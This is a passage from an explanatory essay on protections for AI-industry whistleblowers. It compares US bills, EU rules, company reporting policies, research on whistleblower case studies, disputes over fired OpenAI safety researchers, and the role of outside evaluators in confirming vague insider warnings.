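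The bill has broad support but has made little progress. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act* describes a letter from 22 groups supporting it, but Legisletter's *S. 1792* lists no action since the Senate referred it to a committee in May 2025. In June 2026, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defense bill, which Congress was still debating in early December. Congresswoman Jan Schakowsky's *Schakowsky, Trahan, Kean Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Protect FTC Whistleblowers* (2026) announced a separate House proposal to protect whistleblowers at companies that the Federal Trade Commission oversees.

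Grassley's bill, if passed, would not protect someone who went to a newspaper, and it would do little for Coxon, who had no specific failure to report. Laws like this help people who have details and take them to the authorities. An insider could therefore give the attorney general dates, names and documents, then post only a vague warning in public. Readers who saw only the post could easily think the person had nothing more.

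EU rules let insiders tell the public more. Since August 2026, the EU's whistleblower directive has covered violations of its AI Act. It protects people who go public after reporting to the authorities and seeing no appropriate action, usually within three months. They can go public immediately if they reasonably believe there is an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest. The directive also protects them from liability for breaching confidentiality if they reasonably believed the disclosure was necessary to reveal the violation. These rules could help a researcher in Dublin or Paris, but they probably offer little to someone whose job and contract are in California.

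Testimony to legislators can reach the public without such a law. Saunders's claims about security are in a published Senate transcript. But an invitation to testify does not cancel a contract, and Toner limited her answers for that reason. An insider could instead brief a senator privately. The US Constitution protects members of Congress from lawsuits over what they say in debate, so the senator could read the facts into the record, though that protection may not cover the source.

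### What whistleblowers in other industries did

*Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) examines 30 cases chosen randomly from public lists of notable whistleblowers. The cases date from 1978 to 2020 and come from 15 industries. Half of the whistleblowers made their first report inside the organisation, but at least 83 percent made their last report outside it. This fits the order that the Right to Warn letter proposed, in which people go further outside when earlier attempts fail.

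At least 77 percent reported the wrongdoing while they still worked there, and at least 90 percent understood its general scope and nature. In four out of five cases, it was still going on. These people could therefore give an investigator something definite to look into, unlike an AI researcher who resigns over what a company may do in five years.

Between 57 and 67 percent of the whistleblowers suffered retaliation, and 43 to 57 percent had their careers damaged. (Beri and Baker give ranges because some facts were missing.) Only four sought anonymity, and two of those were later exposed. In at least 40 percent of cases, doubt that anyone would act on the report was a deterrent.

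Beri and Baker acknowledge that the sample has serious limits. It includes only successful cases, so it can't show how often reports fail or which recipient is most likely to act. It also overrepresents famous people, which probably explains why so few were anonymous. The sample doesn't show that AI whistleblowers would fare the same way.

Someone also has to check the reports. The SEC received about 25,000 tips in the 2024 fiscal year, and Beri and Baker cite criticism that only 30 to 50 employees sift them, which would be about 500 to 830 tips each. The agency gave awards to 47 people that year, although a tip can be useful without earning an award. Beri and Baker recommend that an AI whistleblower office have enough staff, accept anonymous tips and advise people who aren't sure whether they have reasonable cause. An official who receives the log of the three-day test would also need someone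 who can understand it.

### What companies have promised their own staff

OpenAI's Raising Concerns Policy, published in October 2024, lets staff report concerns internally, including through an anonymous hotline, and recognises their right to go to government agencies. In that month's version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets rules for managing dangerous AI capabilities, Anthropic promised an anonymous way to report violations, protection from retaliation and a route to the board. It also promised that non-disparagement clauses would not stop people from raising safety concerns publicly or revealing that the clauses existed.

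These promises cover most of the letter's first principle and part of the second. Neither company promised to tolerate the publication of confidential facts if its internal process failed. SB 53 has since made some of the promised measures compulsory. Large developers must give covered employees an anonymous internal channel, send monthly updates to the person who made a report and inform directors every quarter, but none of these updates goes to the public.

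A policy also can't show how a company treats the people who rely on it. The three researchers OpenAI fired in October 2026 had worked with outside safety organisations. Tomek Korbak had been the technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote that OpenAI had encouraged staff to draw on outside expertise, and argued that if people could suddenly lose their jobs for normal conduct, everyone at OpenAI was "left guessing where the line is".

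OpenAI accused three safety researchers it fired of a "breach of trust", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). In *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (2026), Koch, Alex Turner and Amber Scorah report that the researchers deny going beyond their jobs. Mikita Balesni also says he was told that OpenAI had lost trust in him for "speaking too much to third party safety organizations". Koch and his co-writers help whistleblowers, so they are not neutral, and OpenAI has not published the evidence that would settle the dispute. But the case exposes a gap in the law, because neither SB 53 nor Grassley's bill lists outside evaluators like METR among those who may receive a report.

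### Asking an outside body to vouch for the evidence

Outside evaluators could solve much of the problem of vague warnings. Saunders proposed an independent organisation that would receive confidential concerns and be credible enough to tell the public that a company is behaving irresponsibly on a particular issue, without giving the details. Readers would then have a second judgement from people who had seen the evidence.

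Suppose, as in the earlier example, that an insider's vague accusation has raised a reader's probability of serious safety failings from 30 to 63 percent. An outside body then examines the company's test records. It would find the accusation justified at 80 percent of companies with serious failings and at 10 percent of the others. If it says the accusation is justified, the reader's odds rise eightfold and the probability reaches 93 percent. If the body has only repeated what the insider told it, the probability should stay close to 63 percent. The body therefore has to say what kind of records it saw, even if it can't describe their contents.

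*Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) describes a more formal arrangement, in which an outside reviewer checks whether a company follows its own safety framework. It lists several levels of publicity, from nothing to a detailed report. At the lowest useful level, the company only acknowledges that a review took place, which lets people ask for the result and wonder why the company won't give it. A published summary would be far better. Employees may also tell reviewers about problems they have kept from senior management, though some will censor themselves.

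Reviewers need to be free to publish criticism. If a company can block an unfavorable finding, as some AI companies have reportedly tried to do, the public may hear only from reviewers who were satisfied. Bommasani and colleagues recommend both legal safe harbors for outside evaluators and protections for whistleblowers, which makes sense because evaluators and whistleblowers can support each other's accounts.

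### How much should the public hear?

Politics and Rights Review's *Whistleblower Protection Should Follow the Warning* (2026) argues that the law should protect a warning no matter who receives it. OpenAI's recent record supports this argument. According to Koch and his co-writers, the company disclosed the Hugging Face attack only after Hugging Face had announced the breach, and kept at least one other incident quiet for weeks until outside investigators found it. They also cite a complaint that OpenAI refused to tell members of Congress about other incidents. An insider may also reasonably doubt that federal officials will act on a report about catastrophic AI risk when the president has called the fear of extinction a hoax.

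Companies also have good arguments for confidentiality. They spend billions on research that a rival could copy from a few pages of leaked notes, and nobody can take back a dangerous detail once it is online. An employee may also misjudge what is safe to reveal. Even professional reviewers create risks. Homewood and colleagues cite a study that found 247 security incidents caused by third parties at public companies between 2000 and 2020. In one case, an insider at Amazon Web Services discovered a weakness during a security review and later used it to reach Capital One's banking data.

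These arguments justify keeping a security flaw private until the company has had time to fix it. But a rival gains almost nothing from learning that a test lasted three days. At most, the test's length might hint at a launch date, which stops mattering after the launch.

US law could therefore protect employees who publish non-technical safety facts, much as the EU directive protects people who disclose violations of the AI Act. An employee would first report to a regulator and could go public if it took no appropriate action within three months. False accusations would still do damage, so protection should depend on reasonable belief, as it does in SB 53 and Grassley's bill. In the invented case, someone who reported the cancelled test in March could tell a newspaper in July if the regulator had not acted, but would still have to withhold any part of the log that revealed how the model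 worked.
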